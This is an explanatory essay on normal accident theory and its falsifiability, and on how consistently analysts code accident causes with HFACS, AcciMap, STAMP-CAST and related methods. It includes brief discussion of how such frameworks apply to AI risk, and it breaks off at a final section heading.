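Researchers built frameworks from past disasters long before anyone wrote one for AI. The best known is normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania and set out in *Normal Accidents* in 1984. Supporters and critics still disagree about whether any accident in the four decades since could count against the theory.

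### How normal accident theory works

Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the fact that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail sometimes. Engineers add alarms, buffers and backups, which deal with nearly all of these failures one at a time. But occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators.

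Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how moisture leaking from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled cold water for the cooling system. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck, and its indicator misled the controllers. They made the situation worse by following their training, and over half of the reactor core melted.

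According to Perrow, two properties make a system prone to such accidents. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault can turn up in an unexpected place. *Tight coupling* means the system has little slack. Steps cannot wait or change order, and substitutes are available only if somebody designed them in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take over a class.

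| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, assembly lines | Universities, research firms |

Complexity produces failures that staff don't expect, and tight coupling lets those failures spread before anyone understands them. In a system with only one of these properties, staff either understand what is going wrong or have time to find out.

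Perrow doubts that better management can remove the danger. Extra safeguards add parts that can also fail and interact. Tight coupling requires central control, because responses must be fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires local control, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. An organisation can hardly have both. Perrow concludes that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems with the most catastrophic potential.

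Downer uses rough numbers to argue that accidents are inevitable. If a system has a billion possible combinations of small failures, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of disasters is one. If the combinations are also independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The same combination is unlikely to occur twice, so repairing whatever failed last time does little to prevent the next accident.

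### Which accidents count?

Perrow does not count the famous disasters that followed his book as normal accidents, or "system accidents", though they might seem to confirm his theory. He says the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill all involved large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. He calls accidents that result from preventable faults "component failure accidents", and they are far more common than system accidents.

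This restraint is admirable, but it leaves the theory with few accidents to explain. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins (1999) objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, and that its concepts are so poorly defined that nobody can be sure which accidents qualify. He also thinks it is wrong in some crucial respects and of little use for policy. Later writers have added ideas about power and interest groups, which Hopkins believes replace the theory rather than expand it. If he is right, an accident that fits the later version may not support the original claim about complexity and coupling.

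Downer replies that the theory's limited scope is not a defect, because the theory identifies an important class of unavoidable accidents to which other approaches do not apply. That seems right. A theory of fires started by lightning can be sound even though most fires start in kitchens, provided that investigators can recognise a lightning fire without relying on the theory. Downer also answers the complaint that analysts can argue over whether a given accident was normal. He treats the normal accident as an "ideal kind", a pure type that remains useful even when particular cases are ambiguous. This reply is less convincing, because real accidents cannot contradict the theory if none of them has to match the type.

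*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) concludes that the perspective does not appear to be falsifiable, for two reasons. First, a normal accident could still happen tomorrow, however long a system has run safely. Second, an analyst can choose whether a given event counts as a normal accident by changing how the system is defined.

An office building in Binghamton, New York, illustrates the second problem. Dioxins contaminated it, and the organisations involved then fought over the cause, the risk and the cleanup. Perrow classifies the contamination as a simple component failure but suggests that the whole group of organisations can have a system accident. The classification therefore depends on whether the analyst draws the system's boundary around the building or around all the organisations involved.

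The problem with safe records comes from the word "inevitable". If a system has the same chance p of an accident every year, its chance of at least one accident in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a plant has the same independent chance p of an accident each year, its chance of at least one accident in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This approaches 1 as n grows, for any p above zero. Over a century, a plant with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 has a 63% chance of an accident, and a plant with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has a 1% chance. Both will eventually have an accident if they run forever, so calling accidents inevitable does not distinguish the high-risk plant from the low-risk one.

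A rate would make the theory testable. Suppose the theory predicted an average of one system accident in every 1,000 years of reactor operation. The chance of 5,000 years without one would then be less than 1%, so a record like that would be strong evidence against the theory.

Many people feared that computers unable to handle the year 2000 would set off failures around the world. Repairs prevented much of the trouble, but the failures that did occur stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. This conclusion changes the estimate of coupling but not the theory. That is reasonable if somebody can measure coupling separately, but if the spread of failures is the only evidence of tight coupling, no outcome can prove the theory wrong.

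Silvast and Kelman still want engineers to learn Perrow's theory. They argue that even if it is a truism, society does not accept it as one and continues to set itself up for catastrophe. A designer may well benefit from asking which parts of a plant could interact unexpectedly. But Perrow also wants society to give up certain technologies, and a government cannot choose which ones by using a truism that applies to everything that can fail.

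### Testing Perrow's chart

The chart of industries implies that some industries are more prone to system accidents than others, which is a stronger claim than that such accidents are inevitable. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that the accident record contradicts this claim. No nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and commercial aircraft rarely crash, although the theory places both in the most dangerous corner of the chart. Mining sits lower on the chart but has historically been very dangerous.

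These examples are less damaging to the theory than they look, because it concerns system accidents and Perrow attributes most accidents in mining and manufacturing to component failures. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as a dangerous kind of manufacturing, but Perrow lists them among the complex, tightly coupled systems. A fair test would compare only the rates of system accidents, as classified by people who didn't know where each industry sat on Perrow's chart.

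Leveson and colleagues' criticism of how Perrow placed the industries is harder to answer. He rated whole industries, even though two reactors can have very different designs. They would rate the engineered design of each system instead. They also quote a footnote in which he admits that he may have inferred coupling and complexity from "a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents". For example, if air traffic control had few accidents, an analyst might assume that it could not be very complex and then look for evidence of that. Perrow wrote that testing the scheme would require more rigorous concepts and systems he had not examined.

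*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) also disputes the argument that safety measures inevitably add complexity. Backups often do, but engineers can instead replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, separate parts that do not need to be connected, or shape plugs so that they fit only the right socket. The paper therefore calls Perrow's conclusion too pessimistic. Perrow himself recommends loosening the coupling of dangerous systems and says that most have become simpler over time. The remaining disagreement is about how many systems cannot be made safe enough in this way.

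The main rival, high reliability theory, is just as hard to refute. Its founders studied organisations with excellent safety records, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and attributed those records to training, culture and willingness to learn. Leveson and colleagues point out that these researchers chose their cases by outcome, this time good ones. One founder counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues struggle to think of any organisation this definition would exclude.

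Normal accident theory and high reliability theory can each accommodate both a plane crash and a fall in the number of crashes, even though the crash seems to support the first theory and the fall seems to support the second. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, observes that the core arguments have been remarkably stable over the years and that critics still complain about imprecise concepts.

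Some reclassifications are legitimate, however. High reliability researchers cited air traffic control as a complex, tightly coupled system that is nevertheless safe. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is loosely coupled, so its safety supports Perrow's theory. They point out that airspace is divided into separate sectors and that the distances between aircraft leave time to correct mistakes. Anyone can check these facts without looking at the crash record.

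*Normal Accidents* had prompted very few tests of its theory when *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) described a statistical one. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), Wolf studied 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a significant relationship (p = 0.01) between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases of hazardous substances. Wolf links resources to coupling because a tight budget can remove slack.

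The refineries could have shown no such relationship, so at least part of the theory is testable. But "validated" is too strong. A refinery short of money may also neglect maintenance, which would cause ordinary component failures. Both explanations predict the same relationship, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to check whether the releases at poorer refineries more often involved failures that interacted unexpectedly.

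### What investigators look for

The accident reports that framework developers read already reflect a theory, because investigators need some idea of what causes accidents to decide where to look. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). All eight used complex linear models, which, roughly, treat an accident as the end of a sequence in which several factors combine. These factors were generally human, technical, organisational or related to information. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the causes an investigation finds reflect its model's assumptions, and that these causes then become the problems to fix.

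Investigators also have to decide when to stop looking for causes, since every cause has earlier ones. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, describe this choice as arbitrary, so the investigators' assumptions have more influence over which causes they emphasise. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, found that they held different assumptions about how far the "human factor" is the dominant cause of accidents.

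An AI risk framework can fit a set of accident reports because its developers and the investigators share assumptions about what causes accidents. If investigators follow a manual that requires them to look for inadequate procedures, their reports will fit a framework that lists inadequate procedures as a cause, whether or not procedures contributed to the accidents.

Manuals show what investigators are supposed to look for but not how much this affects their findings. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) makes a rare comparison of investigations of the same event. In 2010, a Swedish hospital moved a patient who was recovering from heart surgery to another intensive care unit because of a bed shortage. A nurse found the patient lifeless that night. The hospital investigated for four months and wrote 14 pages, the health authority took 24 months and wrote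 18, and the national accident investigators took 33 months and wrote 81.

Wrigstad and colleagues thought that bodies with such different roles might identify different causes. Instead, all three described the causes as departures from a norm, close to the death in time and place. The three bodies may have agreed because they were right, or because they shared an assumption about where causes lie. They were also not fully independent, since the health authority's job was to judge whether the hospital had done enough. Wrigstad and colleagues favour the shared assumption as the explanation. But they began from the view that investigators choose causes rather than discover them, and that view may have shaped their conclusion.

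### Four ways to make a coding scheme impossible to fail

Researchers who apply a framework to many accidents use a codebook, a set of written rules for assigning cases to categories. Popper asked that a theory rule out some results in advance. A codebook can do this, unless its rules are so loose that every accident fits the framework.

Vague terms are the most obvious problem. Perrow lists eight features of complex systems, including feedback loops, indirect information and limited understanding, but the list sets no minimum number for a system to count as complex. If each feature were independently present in half of all systems, 86% of systems would have at least three and only 14% would have at least six. An analyst who can choose the threshold after seeing the accidents can classify almost any system as complex or simple. Even sympathetic readers apply the terms differently. Perrow's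 chart places assembly lines among the loosely coupled systems, but Downer calls them tightly coupled because one fault stops the whole line.

*Human factors and folk models* makes a similar criticism of "complacency" as an explanation of accidents in automated systems. Researchers need to break a broad idea down into things they can measure, but "complacency" only replaces one label with another. They should define each term by something a coder can count, and fix the threshold before looking at any accident. For example, "complacency" could be defined as a crew skipping more than a fifth of the instrument checks its procedures required.

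A category can also be clearly defined but fit every accident. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, discuss the common claim that human error causes over 80% of accidents. The claim sounds reasonable because people design, build, operate and maintain everything that fails. Investigators can always find errors in hindsight, and they can usually find a broken rule, because staff routinely depart from written procedures even when nothing goes wrong. For every category, the codebook should therefore describe an accident that does *not* belong in it. It should also let coders answer "none of these", and the researchers should publish how often coders chose that answer.

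An analyst who can move a system's boundaries can protect a theory from counterexamples one case at a time. Perrow's book includes several accidents involving a faulty cargo door latch on the DC-10 airliner. Downer argues that these were not normal accidents, because the latch was a single point of failure. Downer is probably right by Perrow's own definition, but he makes the correction in a footnote to his claim that the same normal accident is unlikely to happen twice, and the DC-10 accidents were an apparent exception to that claim. To avoid adjusting boundaries to fit the theory, researchers can take each system's boundary from a document written before the accident, such as its design drawings or operating licence. They should also trace causes back to the same level in every case, whether that is the crew, the company or the regulator. Where two boundaries are equally sensible, they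 can report the result for both.

Finally, coders may infer a cause from the accident it is supposed to explain. Perrow recounts that federal safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. After the release, they returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. The inspectors may have missed real faults the first time. But if the accident is the main evidence of a poor safety culture, the culture cannot also explain the accident.

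A test of an accident theory should count only evidence that would exist even if the accident had never happened. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen used such evidence, a 2003 survey of safety culture at Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas installation. Snorre Alpha had a serious gas blowout a year later, and Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout. If workers had described a good culture and the investigators then found a bad one, either the survey was a poor measure or the investigators had inferred the culture from the blowout. Showing that poor culture predicts accidents would also require surveys from installations that had no blowout. One of Kroll and colleagues' lessons for AI concerns cultures that suppress bad news. Testing it would likewise require staff surveys from AI companies, completed before anybody knew which of them would have an accident.

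### Normal accident theory applied to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy argue that it is "only a matter of time" before AI has a normal accident. They consider modern AI complex because nobody can fully explain how a large model produces its output, and they expect coupling to tighten as developers connect models to one another. They add two risk factors of their own. AI is widely available, and it is incomplete, meaning that it works only up to a certain level of accuracy.

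They are less careful with the theory's categories. They write that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, although Perrow says it was not a system accident. They say that AI fulfils Perrow's criteria exactly, but also that current AI models are not tightly coupled. Two of their examples of tight coupling are a voice assistant that returned pornography when a child asked for a song, and one that let children order toys without their parents' knowledge. These could equally be component failures, such as a speech recogniser that misidentified the words or a shop that did not require a password.

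The forecast gives no date and doesn't define the accident, so nothing could refute it. But Bianchi and colleagues also propose something developers could test. If a language model can operate a car's brakes and steering, they suggest adding a confirmation screen to loosen the coupling. Developers could run the same model in a simulator with and without the screen and count how many of its errors lead to dangerous actions. If the screen made no difference even when drivers read it, that would count against the proposal.

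A screen that caught mistakes would be weak evidence for normal accident theory, because anybody would expect a check to catch some. The theory's distinctive claim is that complexity and tight coupling are especially dangerous *together*. Suppose tight coupling adds two accidents per million tasks in simple systems, and complexity adds two in loosely coupled ones. The theory implies that having both would add many more than four. Developers now connect AI agents in teams that act on one another's output, so they could test this by varying the number of agents and the delay before one acts on another's work. If having both added only about four, the theory would have failed a test of its distinctive claim.

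*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021) combines normal accident theory with its rival, high reliability theory, to build a framework for analysing AI systems before they fail. It treats the two theories as compatible because organisations change. A highly reliable organisation stays safe while its culture and procedures work, but everyday practice gradually drifts from the written rules. If an emergency then demands tight coordination, the staff are unprepared and a normal accident follows. Williams notes that supporters of high reliability theory would say the organisation had by then stopped being highly reliable.

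The combination can explain any safety record. An AI company with no accidents is considered highly reliable, and one that has an accident is assumed to have drifted. Williams also cites researchers who concede that the inevitability of accidents is "immaterial for practical purposes" when a system will be retired long before one is expected.

An auditor could measure drift, though, by recording each month how often a company's engineers released a model without the review its own rules required. The framework implies that companies with more skipped reviews should have more accidents when emergencies come. If they did not, that would be evidence against this part of the framework.

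Williams also rates systems on coupling, complexity, autonomy and other properties, and works through three cases: Roomba cleaning robots, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and HAL-9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Tay had already failed publicly, and HAL's failure was part of the plot. A better test would be to rate new AI systems on the day they are released and later compare the ratings with the harm each one causes per hour of use. If systems with high ratings on these properties did no more harm than the others, the ratings would have failed the test.

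Williams gives an example of a much more specific claim about complexity. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began using controllers that adjust themselves as they run. Some worked steadily for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled again. The explanation is that a steady signal gives the controller too little information to estimate its own settings, so they drift until the controller becomes unstable. The oscillation then supplies the missing information. An engineer can test this explanation by feeding the controller a more varied signal. If the bursts of oscillation continue at the same rate, the explanation is wrong.

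## Do analysts agree when they code accidents?

A codebook with clear rules should lead different people to the same codes. If two trained analysts find different causes in the same accident report, whether a framework fits that accident depends partly on who coded it. Researchers test for this by giving several coders the same cases and measuring how closely their answers match, which is called inter-rater reliability. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which the coders agree, but this can be high even when the codebook is poor.

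### How 92% agreement can be poor

Suppose two coders read the same 100 accident reports and decide whether complacency contributed to each accident. Each coder finds it in six reports, and they agree on 92 of the 100:

| | Coder B finds complacency | Coder B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A finds complacency | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Coder A does not | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

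In 90 of the 92 agreements, neither coder found complacency. At least one coder found it in ten reports, but both found it in only two of those.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each coder had picked six reports at random, both would have said yes to 0.36% of the reports on average (0.06 × 0.06) and no to 88.36% (0.94 × 0.94), so they would have agreed on about 88.7% by chance. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore only about 0.29. If each coder had found complacency in 50 reports, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

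Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead, and works with any number of coders:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The two coders made 200 judgements, 12 of them yes and 188 no. Two judgements drawn at random from this pool would differ about 11.3% of the time. The coders differed on 8% of the reports, so alpha is 1 − 8/11.3, which is also about 0.29.

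The cutoffs for good enough agreement are conventions. In a widely used guide from 1977, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and one between 0.61 and 0.80 as substantial. Klaus Krippendorff is stricter about alpha, treating 0.8 as the standard for reliable data and allowing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

Some statisticians see it as a defect that kappa can be so low when raw agreement is high, but whether it is one depends on what the codes are for. Somebody who only wants to set aside reports unrelated to complacency might be happy with these two coders. But a framework's developers usually want to identify the accidents that complacency helped to cause, and the coders hardly agree on which those are.

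### The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System

Much of the evidence on accident coding comes from one scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed using military aviation accidents. Its 19 categories, such as "decision error" and "inadequate supervision", are grouped into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences.

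*Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014. Most reported acceptable agreement. Agreement tended to be higher when coders had more training and when researchers made fewer changes to the original framework.

Li and Harris (2005), in *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, examined 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force, one of the larger data sets in this literature. They calculated kappa separately for 18 categories and found that it ranged from 0.44 to 0.83, so coding was much more reliable for some categories than for others.

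Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, used far more coders, recruiting 125 safety professionals from several industries who had just taken a two-day HFACS course. Each sorted 95 causes from real accident reports into the 19 categories, with five causes intended for each category. The paper concludes that HFACS is reliable.

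The detailed figures are in a dissertation of the same title by Ergai (2013). When coders had to choose only among the four levels, pairs agreed 85% of the time on average, and alpha was 0.79. For the 19 categories, they agreed 69% of the time, and alpha was 0.67. With 19 equally common categories, chance agreement is only about 5%, so the percentage and alpha are close. Alpha for single categories ranged from 0.46 for decision errors to 0.82 for the physical environment. Nine of the 19 fell below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. "Inadequate supervision" scored 0.51, which is a bad sign for AI frameworks that list inadequate oversight as a cause of accidents.

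These figures also imply a minimum error rate. If every cause has exactly one correct category, at least one coder is wrong whenever two disagree. Pairs disagreed 31% of the time, so the average coder put at least 16% of the causes in the wrong category. The true error rate could be much higher, because coders who agree may also be wrong.

One of the 95 statements shows how the disagreements arise. It describes an electrical operator who "got distracted by an external noise and forgot to take readings". Of the 125 coders, 44% coded this as a skill-based error, 30% as the physical environment, and 22% as an adverse mental state. All three answers are sensible, since the noise caused the distraction and the distraction caused the lapse. Ergai had tried to exclude statements with more than one cause, but three remained. Removing them raised alpha for the categories only from 0.67 to 0.68.

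Ordinary accident reports are full of statements like that one, and the coders' job was also easier than most analysts' in other ways. Ergai had already extracted the causes from the reports, so the coders never had to decide whether something was a cause. Ergai had also tried out the statements on ten graduate students and reworded the confusing ones. Ergai acknowledges that the study tested only how people classify causes, not how they find them.

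### A military version with 147 fine codes

The US Department of Defense adopted its own version of HFACS in 2005. This version has 20 categories, divided into 147 finer codes called nanocodes. Critics had complained that the original scheme was too coarse to identify particular problems or suggest remedies.

In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, O'Connor (2008) tested the fine-grained codes on 123 naval aviators who were training to become safety officers and had practiced with the system for two hours. Of these, 58 read about an accident involving a fixed-wing aircraft and 65 read about a helicopter accident. Each aviator marked which of the 147 codes applied.

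O'Connor measured agreement on each code by comparing how much the answers varied with how much they would vary if everyone had answered at random. For a yes-or-no question, the measure works out at roughly:

agreement = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of aviators who chose the code. The score is 0 if half of them chose it and 1 if all or none did. O'Connor set the threshold for substantial agreement at 0.6, which a code reaches only if about 89% of the aviators give the same answer.

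Seven codes for the fixed-wing accident and ten for the helicopter accident were each chosen by at least half of the aviators, but none of these 17 codes reached the 0.6 threshold. The aviators agreed much more about which codes did not apply. Among the codes that most of them rejected, 72% reached the threshold for the fixed-wing accident and 88% for the helicopter accident. These percentages are much weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the measure does not adjust for how rare a code is. A code that only 5% of aviators choose scores 0.81, even if they all chose it by mistake.

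O'Connor thinks overlapping definitions were part of the problem. For example, "overconfidence" is one code, but the definition of another code, "complacency", also mentions overconfidence, so an aviator who noticed an overconfident pilot could reasonably have chosen either. O'Connor recommended merging or removing at least a third of the codes and giving coders more training.

Such disagreement gives a lone analyst a lot of freedom to decide whether an accident fits a framework. About a third of the aviators who read about the helicopter accident marked fatigue as a cause. If one of them had been promoting a framework that blamed accidents on fatigue, they could have reported in good faith that the accident fitted, even though about two thirds of their classmates read the same summary and did not mark fatigue.

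The aviators worked alone from a written summary, whereas the Navy investigates a real accident with a board that includes a flight surgeon and officers who know about maintenance and operations. Discussing the evidence might lead boards to more consistent conclusions, but a board might also adopt the view of its most senior member. Finding out would require giving several boards the same accident.

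### The dispute over the review

In a 2017 letter to the journal that had published the review by Cohen and colleagues, Bruce Burnham of the US Air Force Safety Center accused them of misrepresenting three studies of the military version, all written or co-written by O'Connor (Burnham, 2017). The review had listed these studies as finding the system reliable because their overall agreement was acceptable. But the studies attributed that agreement to "the high reliability in rejecting nanocodes that clearly did not apply".

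According to Ergai, a 2010 study by O'Connor, Walliser and Philips reported an average agreement of 0.76 among 22 military officers, using a variant of kappa called free-marginal kappa. In its usual form, this variant sets chance agreement on a yes-or-no question at 50%, however rare the category is. For the two coders in the complacency example, who agreed on 92 reports, it gives 0.84 instead of 0.29.

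Burnham also argued that only six of the 14 papers set out to measure reliability, and that five of the six found it inadequate. Three of those five examined the military version and two examined the original HFACS. The one favourable study used only two coders. Burnham added that in October 2015 the Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents because the military version was unreliable.

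In a reply printed with the letter, Shappell wrote that "nanocodes are not HFACS". Organisations write these fine-grained codes to suit their own needs, and Shappell thought the Air Force should have cut the number of codes rather than discard the framework. Shappell also blamed poor results in some studies on untrained coders, small numbers of accidents, and tests that required coders to find the causes before classifying them.

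Two Australian studies, which Ergai summarises, help to judge this defence. In a 2011 study by Olsen, four air traffic controllers and three human factors specialists used HFACS to classify causes that Olsen had already identified in 14 incident reports. They had trained themselves from a workbook. In 2010 Olsen and Shorrock had asked 11 controllers to code two incidents with an Australian military version that also has fine codes. The following table gives the percentage of agreement at each level of detail:

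| Coders | Broad levels | Categories | Fine codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 safety professionals (Ergai) | 85% | 69% | Not tested |
| 4 air traffic controllers (Olsen) | 65% | 36% | Not tested |
| 3 human factors specialists (Olsen) | 56% | 35% | Not tested |
| 11 air traffic controllers (Olsen and Shorrock) | Not reported | 40% | 20% |

In every study that measured more than one level of detail, coders agreed less as the codes became finer. Burnham is right that a good overall score does not show that the fine codes are reliable. Shappell is also right that the failure of 147 fine codes does not refute a scheme with four levels. But fine codes cannot explain Olsen's results, because Olsen's coders used the ordinary categories, with the causes already picked out for them, and still agreed only about a third of the time. Their lack of formal training may partly explain why they agreed less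 than Ergai's coders, which would fit the review's finding that training helps.

Burnham's count also left out the paper by Ergai and colleagues, which had appeared the year before and is the strongest evidence for HFACS. Wiegmann and Shappell were among its authors, so it is not an independent test, but some of its figures reflect poorly on their scheme. Nobody in the exchange cited good evidence that large groups of coders agree when they have to find the causes in a full report themselves.

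Accident coding involves a trade-off between agreement and detail. Coders can agree fairly well that an accident involved an unsafe act, but an airline that learns this still does not know what to change. The usefulness of an agreement figure therefore depends on which categories it covers. If an AI risk framework recommends a different remedy for each of 60 narrow causes, good agreement on its five broad headings does not show that anyone can choose the right remedy.

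### Mapping the causes of a whole accident

HFACS sorts causes into categories, while other methods are meant to show how the causes of an accident worked together. Analysts who use AcciMap arrange the causes on levels from government down to equipment and connect related causes with arrows. Analysts who use STAMP-CAST treat an accident as a failure of control and look for the instructions or feedback that went wrong. In AcciNet, a newer method, analysts link each cause to one of the tasks that people and machines were performing.

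*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry. Two used the AcciMap method and two used STAMP. The causes in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, and the causes in the two AcciMap analyses by 38%. The overlap between analyses that used different methods was as low as 8%. Four analyses of one disaster are too few to rank the methods, but the 8% overlap suggests that the choice of method can matter more than the choice of analyst. This result also fits the earlier evidence that investigators tend to find what their model of accidents leads them to look for.

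Adam Hulme's research group ran a more controlled comparison, described in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023). Thirty safety practitioners analysed the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They received training in all three methods, spent an hour applying each one to the crash, and repeated the exercise four weeks later. The researchers compared each person's two attempts, and also compared the analyses of ten of the more experienced participants with one another.

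To compare two analyses, the researchers treated one as a prediction of the other. A factor placed the same way in both was a hit (H). A placement that appeared only in the predicting analysis was a false alarm (F), and one that appeared only in the other was a miss (M). A placement that neither made was a correct rejection (C). The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four:

MCC = (H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

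Identical analyses score 1 and unrelated ones score 0. The researchers wanted at least 0.8. The typical scores were:

| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The two coders who looked for complacency had two hits, 90 correct rejections, four false alarms and four misses, which gives a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.29. Two people using AcciMap agreed about as well.

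Deciding what led to what was the least repeatable part of any of the methods. When one participant drew an arrow between two causes in AcciMap, another typically drew the same arrow 27% of the time. A month later, participants repeated 36% of their own arrows. In an earlier study by Igene, Johnson and Long, three teams used AcciMap on the same healthcare case and drew 15, 31 and 21 links. Disagreement about arrows matters more than disagreement about which level a cause belongs on, because readers might take the arrows as an AcciMap's main finding.

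Most of the 30 participants were new to the methods, and experts might agree more. But the researchers gave participants lists of the causes and, for STAMP-CAST and AcciNet, a finished model of the system. The researchers acknowledge that the scores would have been lower if participants had built those models themselves.

Better instructions would remove some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. For a thesis on AcciMap, Kate Branford had several people independently analyse the same accident using guidelines written for the purpose. Some differences between their results were trivial, and changes to the procedure could have prevented others. But several were important and arguably unavoidable, because parts of the analysis depended on personal judgement.

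### Do analysts agree with experts?

A code is valid if it is correct. Coders can agree on an incorrect code, so reliability, the extent to which they agree, does not guarantee validity. To test validity, researchers need an independent standard to compare the codes with, and they have usually used expert opinion.

O'Connor's aviators did poorly by this standard. Two psychologists with experience of accident investigation had agreed on 21 fine codes for the fixed-wing accident and 26 for the helicopter accident. O'Connor reports that the aviators chose six of the 21 and nine of the 26 significantly more often than a coin toss would predict. The true number for the fixed-wing accident may be four, because two of the six are missing from the paper's list of codes that at least half of the aviators chose. The aviators significantly disagreed with the experts on eight of the 21 codes and nine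 of the 26. They did much better on the codes the experts had rejected, agreeing with the experts significantly more often than a coin toss would on at least 98% of them.

*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared practitioners' use of AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet with an expert analysis. The three methods achieved similar, moderate results, and Hulme and colleagues concluded that none was satisfactory. The group's 2023 paper describes the correlations with the expert analysis as weak to moderate, again below 0.8.

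The same group ran a similar test of three methods for finding dangers before an accident happens. Analysts use STPA, which is also based on STAMP, to find control actions that could be unsafe. They use EAST-BL to work out what would happen if a link between people or tasks broke, and Net-HARMS to find risks in each task and new ones that emerge when tasks affect each other. Participants applied the methods on two occasions, and the researchers compared their results with each other and with expert analyses. STPA produced the longest lists of risks, but all three methods again had weak to moderate scores for consistency and agreement with the experts, with no significant differences between them. Looking for dangers in advance may avoid the difficulties of hindsight, but these methods were no more repeatable than those used to analyse past accidents.

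### Combining several analysts

A group's pooled analysis can be good even when its members' individual analyses are poor. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared the risks identified by two groups of Net-HARMS users with an expert list. Individuals in both groups performed poorly, but the match with the expert list improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's analyses. Dallat and colleagues concluded that the method is highly valid when analysts pool their work.

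How much pooling helps depends on how it is done. Suppose experts have divided 100 possible risks into 20 real ones and 80 that are not worth worrying about. Ten analysts work independently, and each has a 40% chance of naming any real risk and a 10% chance of naming any of the others. On average, they would produce:

| Which risks go on the list | Real risks found (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) |
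|---|---|---|
| Those named by one particular analyst | 8 | 8 |
| Those named by at least one of the ten | 20 | 52 |
| Those named by at least three of the ten | 17 | 6 |

A list of every risk that any analyst named includes almost all the real risks, but also many false alarms. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits. Keeping only the risks that three or more analysts named avoids most of this problem, at least in this example.

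The improvement depends on the analysts making different mistakes. Ten people who took the same course and read the same briefing may all miss the same risk, and combining their lists would not recover it. For an AI framework, a sensible panel would include people with different training who write down their answers before discussing them.

Dallat and colleagues also asked experts to re-examine the participants' false alarms, and found that some might be credible risks. If so, participants had lost marks for noticing dangers missing from the original list. Dallat and Salmon had written that list themselves, and other experts had reviewed it. This is a natural way to start testing a new method, but it means a high score mainly shows that participants can use the method as its researchers do.

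### When everyone agrees on the wrong cause

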